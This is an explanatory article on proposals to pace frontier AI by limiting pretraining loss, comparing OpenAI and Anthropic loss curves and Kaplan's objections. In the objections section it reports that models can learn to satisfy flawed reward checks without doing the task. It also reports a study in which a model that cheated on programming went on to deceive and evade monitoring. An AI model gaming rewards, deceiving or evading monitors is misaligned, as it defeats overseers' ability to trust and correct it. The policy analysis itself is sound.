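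METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a possible explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from producing many output tokens, as a reasoning model does when it works through a problem. Progress in using output tokens can raise benchmark scores even while loss hardly changes. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so both reward this skill. OpenAI's models have varied over time in how much they relied on each source of progress. METR reviews notes of this kind less thoroughly than its research reports.

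The explanation requires the gains from better use of output tokens to have shrunk by about as much as the gains from lower loss grew, and at about the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index rose by 12 points in both 2025 and 2026. If lower loss supplied one point in 2025 and seven in 2026, better use of output tokens must have supplied 11 in 2025 and only five in 2026. This could have happened if a company moved researchers and chips from one kind of work to the other, or if reinforcement learning was running into diminishing returns.

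This would be fairly easy to test by having the models answer benchmark questions immediately, without reasoning, so that they could hardly benefit from output tokens. Their scores should then plateau until the end of 2025 and rise sharply in 2026, matching the timing of the changes in loss.

An earlier change in the ECI supports the idea that progress has two sources. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts begun in 2024, examined each company's ECI trend before OpenAI published its losses. The highest ECI score began to climb about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, because of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI estimates that the scores of models that don't reason grow by 6 points a year. Anthropic's models showed a similar speedup only in late 2025. OpenAI's capability scores therefore accelerated in the middle of its loss plateau and stayed on their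 existing trend when its loss began to fall.

### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded to OpenAI on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's pretraining losses alongside OpenAI's. Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to recent internal models, and loss falls over time in both companies' charts.

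*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Comparing the shapes also requires some care, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the same increase in scale lowers loss by different amounts on different text. A fall of 0.05 on one company's chart may therefore represent more progress than the same fall on the other's. Changing the test text should not change the date of a bend in the curve, and it should roughly preserve the ratio between the slopes before and after the bend.

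In an update to its November analysis, METR wrote that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR partly attributes the difference to Anthropic's loss having kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been relatively flat. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if OpenAI had stopped scaling its pretraining and then caught up, while Anthropic had never stopped. But OpenAI's postponed runs don't explain why Anthropic sped up. Larger runs across the industry or the growing use of AI in both companies' research might explain it.

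OpenAI and Anthropic could make their published losses comparable by running their base models on the same text and reporting bits per byte. Neither company should supply the text from its own files, since its models may have been trained on similar text. An outside organization could keep a private set of new documents and replace it from time to time.

### GPT-4o and o3

Kaplan argues against relying on loss mainly by comparing the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on AECI, a general capability index that Anthropic computes internally. The scores below come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post.

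| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The losses of GPT-4o and o3 differ by at most 0.002 nats, but their scores differ by 22 points. Most of the score gap comes from reinforcement learning and the long reasoning it taught o3 to do. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third by score. According to 极客慢生活, the pattern is similar but smaller for Anthropic's models, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet having almost equal losses while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

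AECI appears to use the same scale as Epoch AI's public index, but the scores don't match exactly. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.67, close to Anthropic's figure. It gives o3 147.06, with a 90% interval from 145.34 to 148.51, and Anthropic's 149 is just above that interval. o3 is far ahead of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on either figure, so the two-point difference doesn't affect the argument.

The comparison doesn't show that loss is unimportant. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the fairer pair for judging the effect of pretraining, because both answer without a long stretch of reasoning. The one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. In the chess study by Shen and colleagues, the final score depended on both the base model's loss and the amount of reinforcement learning. The same seems to be true of OpenAI's four models, but they varied mostly in reinforcement learning, which therefore accounts for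 most of the differences in their scores.

The GPT-4.5 result is not a reliable rate for converting loss into ECI points. At ten points per 0.027 nats, the fall in OpenAI's loss since February 2026, about 0.12 nats on METR's fit, would have added more than 40 points in under a year. A jump that large would be obvious in the ECI, but METR found no break. Either GPT-4.5 gained some of its points from something other than lower loss, or further reductions in loss now add fewer points, or weaker gains from other sources have hidden the effect.

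### The case for a shared limit

Pachocki wants companies to use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan summarizes the proposal, each laboratory could adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. If the limit were 0.70, a company that forecast a loss of 0.67 for its next model would have to reach the milestone before finishing the run, or stop the run early. OpenAI showed with GPT-4 that such forecasts are feasible, and the developer can check the loss at any point during training.

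Compute is the obvious alternative basis for a limit, since governments and companies can count chips, but a fixed compute limit allows better models whenever training methods improve. The NanoGPT speedrun cut the compute needed to reach a fixed loss many times over, so a compute cap set at the start of that contest would soon have allowed a far better model, while a cap on loss would not have. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking in a personal capacity, who argues that perplexity is a better basis than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. Cotra, also quoted there, calls perplexity a natural measure to build limits around.

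Benchmarks saturate, their questions leak into training data, and a company can change its score by giving the model more time or better tools. Loss is a single number that keeps falling after benchmarks reach their ceilings. Lorica notes that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A company can also measure it before post-training begins, when it hasn't yet produced the model that could do harm.

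A limit on loss would still need a specific value, and there is little evidence for choosing one. OpenAI's chart links one level of loss to a striking new ability, but only after the fact. Setting a limit in advance would require knowing which abilities come next and at what loss, and the records from 2022 to 2026 don't suggest that anyone knows this. Companies would also have to agree on a test text. Mowshowitz thinks that can wait, because the trend in loss within one company's series of models is informative from the start.

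### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He welcomes OpenAI's decision to publish. The objections are to using loss as a limit.

A limit on loss would not account for progress from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 137, but not o3, which scored 149. As 凤凰网 puts it, the less capable model would have hit the barrier first. This objection is decisive against a rule based only on loss. It is weaker against Pachocki's version, which includes other measurements, but those measurements would have to catch models like o3.

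Developers could also raise a model's loss without making the model weaker. Kaplan argues that changes to the training method could do this with almost no downside, and the controlled experiments support this. A constant learning rate in Yano and colleagues' experiments and high weight decay in Han and colleagues' experiments each raised the loss by roughly 0.1 nats. Both produced models that did better after fine-tuning, although the high weight decay also lowered scores on general benchmarks. Those losses were above 2 nats on text that is harder to predict than OpenAI's code, so the same changes would probably raise the loss on that code by less. The increase could still help a company stay within a limit.

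A shared rule could close some of these loopholes by requiring every developer to train a copy of the base model briefly with a falling learning rate and report that copy's loss. Shen and colleagues did something similar to make their saved models comparable. The rule would undo most of the effect of a constant learning rate, but probably not the effect of high weight decay. It also wouldn't stop a company from leaving code out of pretraining, reporting a poor loss on a code test, and later teaching the model to program. A broad test text that changes regularly would make this harder.

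Kaplan's third concern is that a limit could shift effort towards reinforcement learning, which may carry more risk of misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what people intended. In reinforcement learning, a model practices in environments, which are tasks with an automatic check that determines the reward. A company that can't lower its loss further would have a strong reason to build more environments faster. If the check is flawed, the model can learn to satisfy it without doing the task. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of these environments and has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents. 极客慢生活 describes an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive and to evade monitoring, including in situations it hadn't trained on.

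The strength of this effect is hard to judge. Companies were already investing heavily in reinforcement learning with no limit on pretraining, so a limit would add to an existing trend. They could also look for better training methods during the pause, as Lorica notes in discussing Anthropic's reply. When the limit was lifted, they could apply those methods all at once. If gw is right, something like this has already happened at OpenAI, where two years of little growth in pretraining ended in the steepest fall in its record.

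Under Kaplan's alternative, developers would track loss along with how capable a model is after all of its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan says the purpose of pacing is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build better AI systems and people no longer direct the process. Tracking how much AI speeds up AI research addresses that risk most directly. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan sees these measures working together with a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model may help build the next one.

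The two chief scientists agree more than some of the news coverage implies. Both want to use several measures, including loss, but they disagree about how much to rely on it. This matters because the measures become available at different times. A company can forecast loss before a run and check it during the run. It can test a model's overall capability or its skill at evading monitors only once the model exists, and by then it may already be using the model internally. METR reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A limit based mainly on tests of finished models therefore risks taking effect too late, but one based mainly on loss would have missed the step from GPT-4o to o3.
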